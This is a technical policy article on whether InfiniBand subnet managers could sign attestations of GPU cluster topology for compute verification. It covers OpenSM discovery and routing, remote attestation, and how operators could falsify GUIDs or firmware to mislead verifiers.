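# InfiniBand Subnet Managers as Signers of GPU Cluster Topology Attestations

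## What an InfiniBand subnet manager is and why its signature might be wanted

InfiniBand is a networking standard for machines that must exchange data at very high speed. Supercomputers use it, as do many of the clusters of graphics processing units (GPUs) on which companies train large AI models. A single program, the subnet manager, finds every device on the network, assigns each one an address, and sets the routes that the switches follow. To do this, it keeps a map of the entire network.

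That map interests people who work on AI oversight because it is close to a record of which GPUs a developer has wired together. A regulator or treaty partner might ask for a copy, but anybody could have edited a plain file. They might therefore want a topology attestation, which is a signed list of devices, links and routes, with evidence about the machine and code that produced it. But the subnet manager usually runs on a machine that belongs to the company under inspection.

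### The networks in a GPU cluster

Training a large model occupies thousands of GPUs on one job, and they must constantly exchange intermediate results. In April, NVIDIA (2026), the dominant designer of AI chips, published a reference design for its Rubin generation of GPUs that shows the usual wiring. Each server holds eight GPUs. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD*, GPUs within a server exchange data over NVLink, the company's own short-range link, through dedicated switching chips. Traffic leaving the server travels over InfiniBand at up to 800 gigabits per second per port. It passes through a network card called an adapter (formally, a host channel adapter), and each server has eight adapter ports, one for each GPU.

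Cables run from the adapters to "leaf" switches, and from the leaf switches to "spine" switches, which only connect the leaf switches to one another. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a building block of 72 servers, or 576 GPUs, with eight leaf switches and four spine switches. The servers are wired in "rails", meaning that the first port of every server in the unit connects to the same leaf switch, the second port of every server connects to the next leaf switch, and so on. Traffic within a rail therefore crosses only one switch, while traffic between rails or units goes up through the spine switches and back down.

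The switches, adapters and cables of one such network make up a fabric. For the previous generation of servers, NVIDIA (2025) lists 24 switches and 2,304 cables in the compute fabric for 1,152 GPUs, and 100 switches and 9,216 cables for 4,608 GPUs. An inspector could trace the cables by hand, but this would be slow, and the operator could move a cable the next day.

The 2026 design has Ethernet networks for storage and management alongside InfiniBand. In NVIDIA's rack-scale systems, NVLink also extends beyond a single server. The 72 GPUs in a rack share it, and NVIDIA combines 14 such racks into a system of 1,008 GPUs. The InfiniBand subnet manager configures none of these Ethernet or NVLink links, which limits what its map can show.

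### The subnet manager and its map

A subnet is a part of an InfiniBand network managed by one subnet manager; routers can connect several subnets. According to NVIDIA's InfiniBand security guide, the subnet manager is responsible for discovering the physical topology, assigning addresses, establishing paths between end points and "sweeping" the subnet, which means rechecking it for changes such as a rebooted server or a dropped link. Every adapter and switch has a management agent, which is firmware that responds to the subnet manager's queries and applies its settings.

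Devices on the subnet have two kinds of identifier. A GUID is a 64-bit number that a device or port reports for itself; it is stored in the device's memory and normally never changes. A LID is a 16-bit address that the subnet manager assigns, and it is valid only within the subnet. Red Hat's *Configuring an InfiniBand subnet manager* shows the status of a two-port adapter whose GUID is 0xf4521403007be130. The first port's GUID is one higher. That port has LID 3, and the subnet manager has LID 1.

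Switches route packets by LID. Every switch holds a forwarding table, which NVIDIA's *Common Abbreviations and Acronyms* defines as the table "providing the port through which packets should be sent to each LID". When a packet for LID 3 arrives, the switch looks up entry 3, finds, say, port 17, and sends the packet out there. The entry holds only the next step, so finding the whole route from one server to another requires reading the tables of all the switches along the way, together with the cabling between them. The subnet manager can do this easily because it wrote the tables. On a conventional Ethernet network, by contrast, switches learn addresses from passing traffic, and the network can function without any program holding a complete map of it.

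The map lists adapters, not GPUs. The design above happens to have one port per GPU, so counting ports gives the number of GPUs, but a server with a different ratio would look much the same from the network.

Only one subnet manager is active at a time, but it is sensible to run others on standby. When several start up together, the one with the highest configured priority becomes active, and if two have the same priority, the one with the lower GUID does. If the active manager fails, its successor has to reproduce its internal state. OpenSM, the open-source subnet manager, keeps a file on disk with the LIDs assigned to each GUID to help with restarts. NVIDIA's commercial counterpart is the Unified Fabric Manager (UFM), a management product that includes NVIDIA's own subnet manager and that the company also sells as an appliance. Because the active manager, which holds the map, can move to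 a different machine for innocent reasons, the outside party that wants signatures has to be ready to accept more than one signer.

None of this traffic carries a cryptographic signature. NVIDIA's guide describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens, which the receiving device checks by comparing the number in a message with the number it already holds. This check keeps ordinary cluster users from reconfiguring the network, but it doesn't let an outsider verify, later and from elsewhere, that a particular map came from a particular subnet manager.

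### Why an outside party would want the map

Much of the regulation that exists or that researchers have proposed for advanced AI depends on how much computation went into a model. If an operator accurately reports what 4,000 of its GPUs did over three months but omits another 4,000 on the same fabric that worked on the same model, the reported total is wrong by half. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by arguing that nobody can tell whether measurements of a training run are complete without knowing how the cluster was configured and which devices it included.

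*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules and ruling out undeclared uses, in both known and hidden data centres. A map of the fabric would help mainly in the known data centres, where a verifier could compare the equipment it lists with the operator's declarations and spot racks that no declaration covers. The map would not reveal hidden sites or show what any GPU computed. The paper's six main approaches rely on security features in the chips, separate monitoring devices and people, and do not include the network's management software.

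United States policy once came close to making network topology a legal matter. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required the Commerce Department to collect reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. Its interim definition, in the Federal Register (2023), covered machines in a single data centre, "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second for AI training. Two machines are transitively connected if a chain of fast links joins them, even when no cable runs directly between them.

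Under this definition, wiring alone can put a cluster over the threshold. NVIDIA rates the eight-GPU Rubin server at 140 petaFLOPS for training with 8-bit numbers, or 1.4 × 10^17 operations per second. A fabric of 576 such servers (4,608 GPUs) comes to about 8.1 × 10^19, which is under the threshold. Two such fabrics count as separate clusters, each under the threshold, provided that no other fast network joins them. Connecting their spines with cables makes them one cluster of 9,216 GPUs at about 1.6 × 10^20, well over the threshold. The operator needs no new GPUs to do this, and the electricity meter would not show the difference unless the work changed too.

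Yet the order required owners to report only the existence and location of each cluster and its total computing power. The rule that Commerce proposed to carry it out, in the Federal Register (2024), raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second and dropped the condition that the machines be in one data centre. Companies would email a notice every quarter and then answer the department's follow-up questions within 30 days. The listed topics for those questions were models, their security and their test results. The department could have added a question about network layout, but the proposal did not require companies to provide evidence of it.

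The White House revoked the order in January 2025, and nothing comparable had replaced it by the spring of 2026. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed the approaches of the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them rely on figures that developers report about themselves. None had an independent technical means of checking those figures, so none required a signed map of a cluster. American export rules might have been another route, but they were unsettled. Commerce told its officials in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion rule of that January, and the government withdrew a later draft rule on AI chips on 13 March 2026, before publication, according to BTW Media's *US withdraws proposed rule on AI chip export controls*. Ansari's survey dates from April, so it does not cover rules from later in the year. On this evidence,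 demand for topology attestations is prospective. It would come from a future rule or treaty, or from a developer that wants to prove a claim about itself.

### Who could supply it

O'Gara and colleagues considered which part of a cluster could report its configuration. For what they call a "friendly actor", the easiest source is probably management software, such as UFM for the network, since it already shows operators much of how their cluster is put together. They doubt, however, that a government could mandate such software and use it to enforce restrictions without opening up cheap ways to tamper with it or get around it. They add that clusters differ in layout and mix equipment from several suppliers, each with its own tools.

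The alternative is to rely on the individual devices and their firmware, which an operator may find harder to alter. However, adapters and switches receive information only about the devices directly connected to them, and a server's main processor can read its own network interfaces but may have no information about the rest of the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues turn instead to encrypting the traffic between chips, so that whoever controls the keys can control how many chips work together. They leave the choice among management software, switches and chips as an open research question.

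Their doubt about management software is a judgement from an August 2024 workshop, and they describe no attempt to break UFM or similar software. It also concerns software that would stop an operator from connecting too many chips, whereas a signed map would only require the subnet manager to report. The objection about tampering still applies almost equally, because an administrator with full control of a server needs little skill to edit a file before it is sent or replace the program that writes it. For the subnet manager to be useful to an outsider, something has to make such tampering visible.

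### What remote attestation adds

Remote attestation is the standard technique for this. Three parties matter here. The operator runs the cluster, the signer is the component that produces the signature, and the verifier is the outside party that checks it. An ordinary digital signature involves a private key, which only the signer should have, and a matching public key, with which anyone can check the result. It shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly these bytes. If the operator can copy the private key, or can make the signer sign whatever it likes, that is worth very little. Attestation therefore adds evidence about the state of the machine on which the signing took place. O'Gara and colleagues give the outline, to which practical schemes add a safeguard against replay:

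1. A security chip in the signer's machine creates a key pair. The private key stays inside the chip. The verifier obtains the public key in advance, normally with a certificate from the manufacturer to show that it belongs to a genuine chip.
2. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before.
3. The machine supplies its measurements. These are hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the firmware or software changes.
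4. The chip signs the measurements and the nonce together. For a topology attestation, a hash of the map has to go in as well, or the operator could staple a good report about the machine to a false map.
5. The verifier checks the signature, makes sure that the nonce is its own (otherwise the operator could be replaying last month's answer) and compares the measurements with those of software it has examined and accepts.

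Each stage of a computer's start-up loads the next, so a compromised early stage could misreport everything after it. The chain therefore has to begin with a component that the verifier trusts, called the root of trust. This is typically a small piece of code that the manufacturer has fixed in the hardware, along with the chip that protects the key. No measurement can verify the root of trust, so the verifier's confidence in it depends on who made it and how hard it is to attack physically.

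Two mechanisms build on the root of trust, and people often confuse them. With secure boot, each stage checks a signature on the next and refuses to start it if the signature is missing or wrong. With measured boot, each stage takes a hash of the next, records it, and then starts it regardless. The record usually goes into a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip with special registers, the platform configuration registers or PCRs. While the machine is running, software cannot set these registers to a value of its choosing. It can only extend them:

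$$\text{PCR}_{\text{new}} = H(\text{PCR}_{\text{old}} \,\|\, H(\text{code}))$$

Here *H* is the hash function and the double bar means concatenation. The final register value depends on every piece of code recorded and the order in which it was loaded, so a later program cannot erase the record of an earlier one. The TPM's signed report of its registers is called a quote.

Secure boot stops a machine from booting unapproved code, but it produces no evidence that a remote verifier could use to confirm it was switched on. Its protection also depends on whose keys the machine accepts. On many servers, the owner can install its own keys, and an operator that does so can approve and boot a doctored subnet manager. Measured boot would also let the doctored program run, but the hash in the quote would differ from the one the verifier expects. If the maker controls the boot keys, as may be the case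 with a network switch, the operator could not approve its own software this way.

Even a valid quote only identifies the code. An unaltered copy of OpenSM, on a machine whose measurements are all correct, will still record whatever the management agents report. If an adapter reports a false GUID, the subnet manager will include it in the map and sign it. When the operator owns the subnet manager's machine and every device it queries, what a verifier may conclude from a signed map depends first on how the subnet manager builds the map and which entries it can check.

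## How the subnet manager builds its map, and how far each entry can be trusted

When a subnet manager starts on a new fabric, it has almost no information beyond which port of its own machine it is using. The other devices have no LIDs and the switches have no forwarding tables, so it can't send queries by address. It maps the fabric by sending direct-routed packets, which carry their whole route as a list of port numbers. According to O'Reilly's *Packet Routing During Discovery*, the manager also needs these packets when it already has a device's LID but some switches on the way have no forwarding tables yet.

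*ib smi*, a header file in the Linux kernel, defines the format of these packets. Each is 256 bytes long, with 64 bytes each for the outgoing path, the return path and the data. Another eight hold the M_Key, the management key that a device may require before it carries out a request. A hop count gives the length of the route, and a hop pointer marks the packet's progress along it. Each switch writes the port at which the packet arrived into the return path, then sends the packet out of the port listed next in the outgoing path. At the far end, the management agent puts its answer in the data field, and the packet returns along the recorded path.

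The next steps vary by subnet manager. Those below follow the source code of the community version of OpenSM. OpenSM (2019) describes its release 3.3.23, which added support for links at 50 gigabits per second per lane, a quarter of what the newest hardware reaches. NVIDIA's own subnet manager is based on OpenSM but is more recent, with release notes dated November 2025 (NVIDIA, *MLNXSM (InfiniBand Subnet Manager) Utility Release Notes v5.25.1*, 2025), and may differ in the details.

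### A sweep of two switches and three adapters

Suppose the subnet manager runs on a server with adapter A. Adapter A connects to port 1 of Switch 1, adapter B to port 2 of Switch 1, and adapter C to port 1 of Switch 2. Two cables connect the switches, one joining port 3 on each and the other joining port 4 on each. For readability, the GUIDs in this example have two characters instead of sixteen.

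OpenSM begins with a heavy sweep, which explores the whole subnet. The sweep, controlled by the source file *osm state mgr*, starts with a "NodeInfo" query that travels zero hops, to the adapter in the subnet manager's own machine. The next query travels one hop and sets off a "chain reaction", in the words of a code comment. The reply to a NodeInfo query gives the device's type, its number of ports, its GUID and the number of the port at which the query arrived. If the device is a switch, the subnet manager requests information about each of its ports and sends another NodeInfo query through every port that is up, with a path one hop longer. The chain ends at adapters because they do not forward these packets.

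| Path of the query | Reply | Link that the subnet manager records |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adapter, GUID A1, port 1 | None (its own adapter) |
| 0, 1 | Switch, GUID 51, port 1 | A1 port 1 to 51 port 1 |
| 0, 1, 2 | Adapter, GUID B1, port 1 | 51 port 2 to B1 port 1 |
| 0, 1, 3 | Switch, GUID 52, port 3 | 51 port 3 to 52 port 3 |
| 0, 1, 4 | Switch, GUID 52, port 4 | 51 port 4 to 52 port 4 |
| 0, 1, 3, 1 | Adapter, GUID C1, port 1 | 52 port 1 to C1 port 1 |

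The path always starts with a zero. In the last row, the query leaves A through port 1, Switch 1 through port 3, and Switch 2 through port 1.

OpenSM gets the two ends of a link record from different sources. When it sends a query, it records the device and port through which the packet will make its last hop. When the reply arrives, OpenSM's *osm node info rcv* takes the near end of the link from that record and the far end from the reply. In the third row, the subnet manager addressed its query to leave through port 2 of Switch 1, but its only evidence that B1 is there is the reply.

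The subnet manager also counts devices by GUID. Two replies carried GUID 52, so it records one switch with two cables to Switch 1. If a port seems to have two different neighbours, OpenSM repeats the query several times before it reports a duplicate GUID, because someone may have moved a cable during the sweep.

On an adapter, OpenSM can request port information only for the port that replied. According to a comment in the code, it is "not allowed" to ask about the others. If adapter B had a second port cabled to another network, the reply would show that the adapter has two ports but not where the second cable goes.

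### Addresses, routes and forwarding tables

Once the replies are in, OpenSM removes any previously known ports that it did not find this time. It then sets up partitions, which are groups of ports that may exchange traffic, and assigns LIDs, beginning with its own port. By default, it keeps existing LIDs where it can. According to OpenSM's *osm lid mgr*, the subnet manager works out a LID for each port, sends the port an update if its LID has to change, and stores the result on disk. If an update gets lost, the port and the subnet manager can end up with different LIDs for that port. OpenSM therefore checks its records for such mismatches and, if it finds one, clears the doubtful LID and schedules another heavy sweep.

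Suppose that A gets LID 1, Switch 1 gets LID 2, B gets LID 3, Switch 2 gets LID 4 and C gets LID 5. The OpenSM manual describes the default routing method, "Min Hop", which has two stages. The first calculates how many hops each LID is from each switch port. The second goes through the switches and picks, for every LID, the port with the fewest hops. If two ports tie, the one that leads to fewer LIDs so far wins. If OpenSM takes the LIDs in order and a complete tie goes to the lower port number, the result for this fabric is:

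| Destination | LID | Output port on Switch 1 | Output port on Switch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter A | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Switch 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Adapter B | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Switch 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Adapter C | 5 | 4 | 1 |

Port 0 is a switch's internal management port. Packets from B to C cross the cable between the port 4s, while packets from C to B return over the other cable. The two directions can take different routes, so the map has to include both.

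The subnet manager then writes these columns into the switches. It sends a forwarding table in blocks of 64 one-byte entries, and each block exactly fills the data field of a management packet. *Issues with osm_lin_fwd_tbl.h* (Ficet, 2008) discusses the coincidence of the two sizes. One packet per switch is enough here. When the remaining settings are in place and the ports are active, OpenSM writes "SUBNET UP" to its log and ordinary traffic can flow.

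### Keeping the map up to date

After that, OpenSM does a light sweep every ten seconds unless the operator has changed the interval. It asks each switch for its SwitchInfo, a short record with one bit that the switch sets when any of its ports changes state. If the bit is set, or the switch returns an error, OpenSM's `osm_sw_info_rcv` triggers a heavy sweep, during which the subnet manager clears the bit. The light sweep also retries ports that are up but whose neighbour has never replied. It does not repeat the NodeInfo queries to adapters, so it would not detect an adapter that began to report a different GUID without dropping its link.

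Devices can also report changes between sweeps by sending a message called a trap. *Understanding Mellanox OpenSM config*, a post on NVIDIA's forum, includes a log of this. A switch (LID 101, path 0, 1, 4, 18, 27) sent trap 128, which reports a change in a link's state. OpenSM started a heavy sweep within a millisecond and logged "SUBNET UP" about 0.12 seconds later. The same switch sent another trap just over a second after the first. The cause was one faulty cable, and the user who posted the log blamed the constant sweeps for crashing the network. In a fabric with thousands of cables, some will always be failing or under repair, so two maps made a minute apart may well differ even if neither is falsified.

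A map that nobody has falsified can still be out of date or incomplete. An operator can turn sweeping off by setting the interval to zero, or run OpenSM with an option that makes it configure the subnet once and then exit. The ports stay active and the cluster keeps working while the last map gets older. A verifier would therefore want to know when the last heavy sweep finished, because a running program or a recent file date doesn't show that the map is current.

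Ordinary bugs can have the same effect. In 2009, Kliteynik, in *[PATCH] opensm/osm_state_mgr.c*, described a fault affecting a subnet manager that ran on the only switch in a fabric. If it started while the switch's external ports were still coming up, it could record them all as down and then clear the bit that would have made it check them again. After that, it would run only light sweeps and never detect those ports. The patch forces a heavy sweep in this situation. Without it, a signature on the resulting map would have been valid even though the map was wrong.

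Lost packets are a more common reason for gaps. NVIDIA notes in its security guide that management packets travel on a "lossy" channel, where a busy link may drop them. By default, OpenSM waits 200 milliseconds for a reply and retries three times. Its *osm drop mgr* tries to distinguish a lost link from what a comment calls a "hiccup". If a port has disappeared but the port at the other end of its cable still reports an active link, OpenSM forces another heavy sweep. OpenSM logs an "Unknown remote side" error for any port that is up but has no identified neighbour. Those ports should interest an inspector because each is connected to something missing from the list of devices.

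### Where each entry comes from

The subnet manager sets some of the values in its map itself, takes others from the switch nearest to the link, and copies the rest from whatever device replied. The finished map lists every device and link in the same format, regardless of where the values came from.

| Entry | Origin | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| LID | The subnet manager's decision | The port's reply when it receives the LID |
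| Partition | The subnet manager's decision, following the operator's configuration | The replies of the devices that enforce it |
| Intended route | The subnet manager's calculation, or a file from the operator | The switch's reply when it receives its forwarding table |
| Near end of a link | The path of the subnet manager's query | Correct forwarding by every switch on that path |
| Link up or down, width, speed | The switch, about its own port | The other end should report the same width and speed |
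| Port number at the far end | The neighbour, about itself | Often, for links between switches, a second query from the other side |
| GUID, device type, number of ports | The neighbour, about itself | Only a check for duplicate GUIDs |
| Text description, such as a server name | Usually software on the neighbour's server | Nothing |
| Route that traffic actually took | Not in the map | Nothing |

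If the subnet manager's code is genuine, its signature is good evidence for the first three rows, at least as a record of what it decided. But a regulator would care more about other entries. LIDs are arbitrary numbers, while the number of adapters in a cluster depends on GUIDs and device types, which the subnet manager has the least evidence for. Whether adapters and switches can falsify these values depends on their firmware.

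Partition entries deserve an intermediate level of trust. They would be direct evidence for an operator's claim that two customers share a fabric but cannot exchange data, but they are easy to change. OpenSM rereads its configuration files when it starts a heavy sweep, which an administrator can trigger with a single command. Without a partition file, it puts every port in one default partition with full membership. A signed partition list supports a claim about separation on the day of the sweep, and a verifier would need a series of lists to support a claim about three months of training.

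Width and speed come from PortInfo, the record that a management agent returns for a port. Width is the number of lanes and speed is the rate of each lane, so a link of width 4x at 100 gigabits per second per lane carries 400 gigabits per second. PortInfo gives three versions of each value: what the port supports, what its settings allow, and what it is using. The difference could matter legally because the interim definition in Executive Order 14110 required networking of *over* 100 gigabits per second. If an operator restricted that 4x link to a single lane, it would run at exactly 100 and fall outside the definition, and the operator could restore the other three lanes after an inspection. A map that lists only the current rate would not show this, so it ought to include the supported rate as well.

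A switch's report about its port is somewhat better evidence than a neighbour's report about itself, because two devices set up each link. If the switch reports a link width of 4x and the adapter reports 1x, one report is wrong, and the subnet manager can detect the conflict from its own records. This check helps little if the operator controls the firmware at both ends.

### What the path of a packet proves

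A direct-routed packet gives the subnet manager some control over which device answers. The query with the path 0, 1, 2 should leave Switch 1 through port 2 and reach whatever is at the end of that cable. A device elsewhere in the fabric cannot normally receive this query or reply to it.

It does not show which device answered. The device on port 2 can put any GUID in its reply. Switch 1 handles the packet in both directions, so doctored firmware there could drop the query, making B disappear from the map, or write the reply itself. In the example, every packet to Switch 2 and adapter C also passes through Switch 1, so its firmware could invent both devices and the subnet manager could not detect this.

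Trust in an entry thus depends on every switch along the path and weakens with distance from the subnet manager. Unlike the example, real fabrics such as the one in NVIDIA's Rubin design let the subnet manager reach a leaf switch through several spines, so a false report about the leaf switch from one spine would contradict the others. Adapters can't be checked this way, because each adapter port has one cable to one leaf switch, and the subnet manager has no second route for checking what that switch and adapter report.

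### Intended routes and actual routes

The forwarding tables record the routes the subnet manager assigned, but packets can deviate from those routes in several ways.

The most common is adaptive routing. NVIDIA's *Subnet Manager* describes it as a feature that automatically moves traffic to less congested paths, and the subnet manager has to enable it before it takes effect. In the example, the table sends packets for C out of port 4 on Switch 1. With adaptive routing on, the switch could send some of them through port 3 if port 4 were busy. The map would still list the links correctly and show that B can reach C, but it could no longer show that a particular cable carries the traffic between them. A verifier that wanted to see all the traffic between two parts of a cluster by monitoring a few cables would have to cover every path the switches are free to choose. An accurate map should therefore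 state whether adaptive routing is on and, if it is, list the permitted ports for each destination.

NVIDIA's embedded subnet manager, which runs on the switch itself, does not support adaptive routing. Its tables are therefore a closer guide to the actual routes, but a large training cluster would probably perform worse without adaptive routing.

Route files are another source of error. OpenSM can load forwarding tables from a file instead of calculating them, but according to its manual, this method works "with no reaction to real topology". OpenSM doesn't check whether a port is connected. If an operator supplied a file that sends LID 5 to an empty port, the subnet manager would write that route to the switch and include it in its map. The verifier can catch this particular mistake by following every route through the list of links and checking that it ends at the right device.

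The verifier can test whether the signed routes work, but rerunning the routing algorithm on the signed list of links often won't reproduce the signed tables, even if nobody has tampered with them. The operator can choose from nine routing methods, set a random seed that scatters routes over equivalent ports, or change the order in which OpenSM processes destinations. Even a verifier that has all of these settings may get different tables, because OpenSM leaves a route alone after a cable change unless the change forces it to move. Two fabrics with identical cabling can therefore have different and equally valid tables.

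Finally, a switch's forwarding table may change after the subnet manager has written it, or the switch may have reported it falsely. OpenSM's *osm switch* shows that OpenSM keeps two copies of each table, the one it last calculated and its record of what the switch holds. In *osm lin fwd rcv*, it fills in the second copy from the switch's reply to each write, and it can log an error if the two copies differ. This is a reasonable way to find lost packets, but it can't detect firmware that returns the correct block and then forwards packets differently. It also misses later changes by someone else with the management key, because the light sweep's SwitchInfo request does not return the table's entries.

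The subnet manager could read the tables back from the switches, and OpenSM contains code to do so, but its developers have disabled it. In a source comment, they write that the code "was fully debugged" and give two reasons for disabling it: OpenSM doesn't support taking over an existing multicast configuration silently, and collecting the multicast tables (used for packets that go to many destinations at once) can create a lot of extra traffic at start-up. Neither is a strong reason against occasionally reading the ordinary tables as evidence. A fabric with 4,608 GPUs and 100 switches has about 4,700 LIDs if every adapter port and switch gets one. Reading the ordinary tables would then take 74 blocks per switch, or 7,400 small packets for the whole fabric.

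Reading the tables back would reveal changes that an administrator or a faulty program had made without going through the subnet manager. It would not catch a switch whose firmware misreports the tables, because the management agent that answers the request is part of that firmware.

For many purposes, the verifier doesn't need the routes. It can tell whether 9,216 GPUs form one cluster or two from the devices and links alone, even if a route is wrong. Routes matter when an operator claims that parts of a connected fabric do not communicate, or that certain traffic must pass through a certain point.

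### How to get the map out

OpenSM already writes most of the map to disk. By default, it puts "opensm-subnet.lst", which lists the subnet, and "opensm.fdbs", which holds the forwarding tables, in the server's log directory. A cache directory contains "guid2lid", which holds the LID assignments, and "neighbors", which holds the GUIDs at the two ends of every link. It also contains "guid2mkey", which stores management keys, so an operator should not share the whole directory. Other programs can request topology and forwarding tables over the network from the subnet administrator, a service that runs alongside the subnet manager and answers from its records.

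NVIDIA's security guide shows what a single link record can look like. The company's static topology file, which an operator can use to tell the subnet manager what it ought to find, has six fields per entry. For the link between Switch 1 and adapter B, they would be:

| Switch GUID | Port | Neighbour GUID | Neighbour port | Neighbour type | Link state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 2 | B1 | 1 | HCA (adapter) | Active |

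This format leaves out width and speed. The topology files in NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Cluster Bring-up Procedure* include them, but identify devices by name instead of GUID. A typical line, under a heading with the model and name of the switch, is:

`P1 -4x-100G-> HCA_mlx5_8 cl02s01dgx01 U1/P1`

It means port 1 of the switch has a four-lane link, at 100 gigabits per second per lane, to the adapter "mlx5_8" in the server "cl02s01dgx01". A script generates the file from a spreadsheet in which the installers list the rack and shelf position at both ends of every cable. This is the only record described here that contains physical locations. It is also a plan that people typed in before or during installation, and no device has confirmed it.

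UFM can compare the discovered topology with a "master topology" and list the differences, and it can do this periodically. Operators use the comparison to find miswired cables. A verifier should be careful with the result because the operator chooses the master, either by uploading a file or by selecting the latest topology that UFM discovered. If an undeclared rack was already connected when the operator selected the discovered topology, later comparisons will show no differences.

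Some tools bypass the subnet manager's records and query the devices directly. *smpquery*, part of infiniband-diags, displays a device's NodeInfo, PortInfo, SwitchInfo or partition table, and takes either a LID or an explicit path. *ibtracert* traces the route between two LIDs; NVIDIA's *Appendix* gives an example command. An inspector with a machine on the fabric could use these tools to spot-check a signed map, if the management keys allow it. This would reveal an edited file or a subnet manager that had left out a rack the inspector knew about. But the replies come from the same management agents that supplied the original map, so an adapter with a false GUID in its firmware would give the inspector the same false GUID.

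## Whether adapters and switches tell the subnet manager the truth

A subnet manager with unmodified code can still sign a false map, because it copies GUIDs and device types from the devices' own replies. In the example fabric, suppose the operator declares adapter B to an inspector, then moves B's server to an undisclosed site, connects a different server to port 2 of Switch 1, and sets the new adapter's GUID to B1. The next heavy sweep produces the same map as before, with a valid signature.

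A false GUID changes which adapter appears in the map but not how many there are, while a false device type can hide equipment. The subnet manager stops exploring when it reaches an adapter, so if Switch 2 ran doctored firmware that presented it as a two-port adapter, the map would end there and omit adapter C. This would take the operator some work, because C would get no LID from the subnet manager and Switch 2 would have to disguise all of C's traffic as its own, at full speed.

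### A GUID is a setting in flash memory

Two NVIDIA publications differ on how hard it is to fake a GUID. A developer blog post, *InfiniBand Multilayered Security Protects Data Centers and AI Workloads*, describes GUIDs as hard-coded and concludes that this makes spoofing "nearly impossible". The company's security guide, *Security in InfiniBand*, explains that devices keep their GUIDs in flash memory. It warns that an untrusted adapter could misreport both its GUID and its type, and advises that the subnet manager should not trust the adapter's response.

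Oracle's experience supports the guide. Oracle rents out whole servers in GPU clusters and gives customers root access, meaning full administrative control. When it added InfiniBand to these clusters, its engineers learned that anyone with root access to an adapter can change the adapter's GUID. The blog post's claim may hold for users without root access, but an operator has root access to every server it owns.

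Changing a GUID does not seem to require modified firmware. Oracle configures its adapters to accept only signed firmware, which stops customers from installing their own, but it still needed a separate defence against altered GUIDs. A verifier could therefore confirm that every adapter runs genuine firmware without learning whether the GUIDs are original. Reported device types are probably more trustworthy, since NVIDIA's guide associates false types with a compromised adapter.

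Outsiders have studied these weaknesses less than those of ordinary networks. In a 2019 US Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *A Framework for Cyber Vulnerability Assessments of InfiniBand Networks*, Schmitt found that nobody had yet investigated InfiniBand's security thoroughly. InfiniBand's designers had expected data centres to be separate from the internet and left out protections such as packet encryption. Schmitt tested several basic attacks, including address spoofing. Oracle's engineers still found little detailed public guidance when they began their work, and joined the industry association to get access to the specifications.

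### The management key

A device uses the M_Key to check that a management request comes from the subnet manager, but the subnet manager can't use it to check that the device's reply is true, which is the check a verifier needs.

Changing a device's settings requires the key whenever one is in force. The rules for reading depend on the protection level:

| Level | Reading the device's records | What a PortInfo query without the key returns |
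|---|---|---|
| 0 | No key needed | The record, including the M_Key itself |
| 1 | No key needed | The record, with zero in place of the M_Key |
| 2 and 3 | Key needed | Nothing |

At level 0, anyone who can send a query can read the key and then use it to change settings, so this level protects against little more than accidents.

A lost key could leave a fabric unmanageable, so each key has a lease period. When a device receives a request with the wrong key, it drops the request, can alert the subnet manager, and waits for a response. If none arrives before the lease runs out, the device stops enforcing the key and a new subnet manager can take over. NVIDIA's *Security Features*, part of the UFM manual, gives a default lease of 60 seconds. A lease of zero never expires.

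The subnet manager can use one M_Key for the whole fabric or a different one for each port. In the second case, it calculates each key by hashing the port's GUID together with a secret seed:

$$K_{\text{port}} = H(\text{port GUID},\ \text{seed})$$

A tenant who extracts the key from one adapter can't work out the other keys without the seed. NVIDIA's software can also replace the keys periodically. It makes each new key by hashing fresh random data, the port's GUID and the key type with SHA-512. NVIDIA's *Practical Guidelines* recommends replacing keys every 24 hours and sets a minimum interval of ten minutes. Devices that can't hold two keys at once keep their old keys.

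The subnet manager uses the GUID to calculate the key, but the key doesn't authenticate the GUID. If an adapter reports a false GUID, the subnet manager installs a key calculated from it, and every later check succeeds.

The M_Key also can't serve as a signature. Every request to a port carries the same M_Key, whatever the request contains, until the subnet manager replaces it, and both the device and the subnet manager know it. A recording of their exchange therefore can't prove to a third party who wrote which part. The operator could fabricate the whole exchange, because the subnet manager stores the keys in files on its own machine. According to NVIDIA's security guide, InfiniBand keys are not used in cryptographic operations, although the company wrote in June 2026 that InfiniBand separates tenants "cryptographically and logically".

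The stricter levels also make inspections harder. At level 2, which NVIDIA recommends, diagnostic tools that use management packets stop working unless they have the destination port's key. An inspector spot-checking a signed map with *smpquery* would therefore need to get the keys from the operator. The operator would have good reason to hesitate, because the M_Key that lets an inspector read a record also lets them change the device. As a compromise, the operator could hand over the keys for a single inspection and replace them immediately after. A wrong key would be obvious because the device would not respond.

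### Defences against outsiders, tenants and the operator

NVIDIA's other defences protect the operator against people such as an outsider who plugs a device into the fabric or a tenant with root access to a rented server. The verifier of a topology attestation also has to consider a dishonest operator, who controls the settings of all these defences.

Duplicate-GUID detection is the simplest check. If two devices report the same GUID, the subnet manager isolates both because it can't tell which is the original. A tenant could exploit this to disconnect another customer's adapter. Early versions of OpenSM could exit with a fatal error instead of isolating the devices, even when the apparent duplicate was only a port that someone had moved during a sweep, a fault that Khapyorsky (2007), in *[PATCH 2/4] opensm*, set out to reduce. Detection works only if both devices are on the same fabric.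 In the opening example, the real adapter B is at another site, so the subnet manager finds no duplicate.

To keep unknown machines from taking control, the active subnet manager ignores takeover requests from any GUID that is not on the list of allowed subnet managers. Because this check also relies on GUIDs, it makes sense to combine it with the SM_Key, a separate secret that subnet managers check when one hands over to another.

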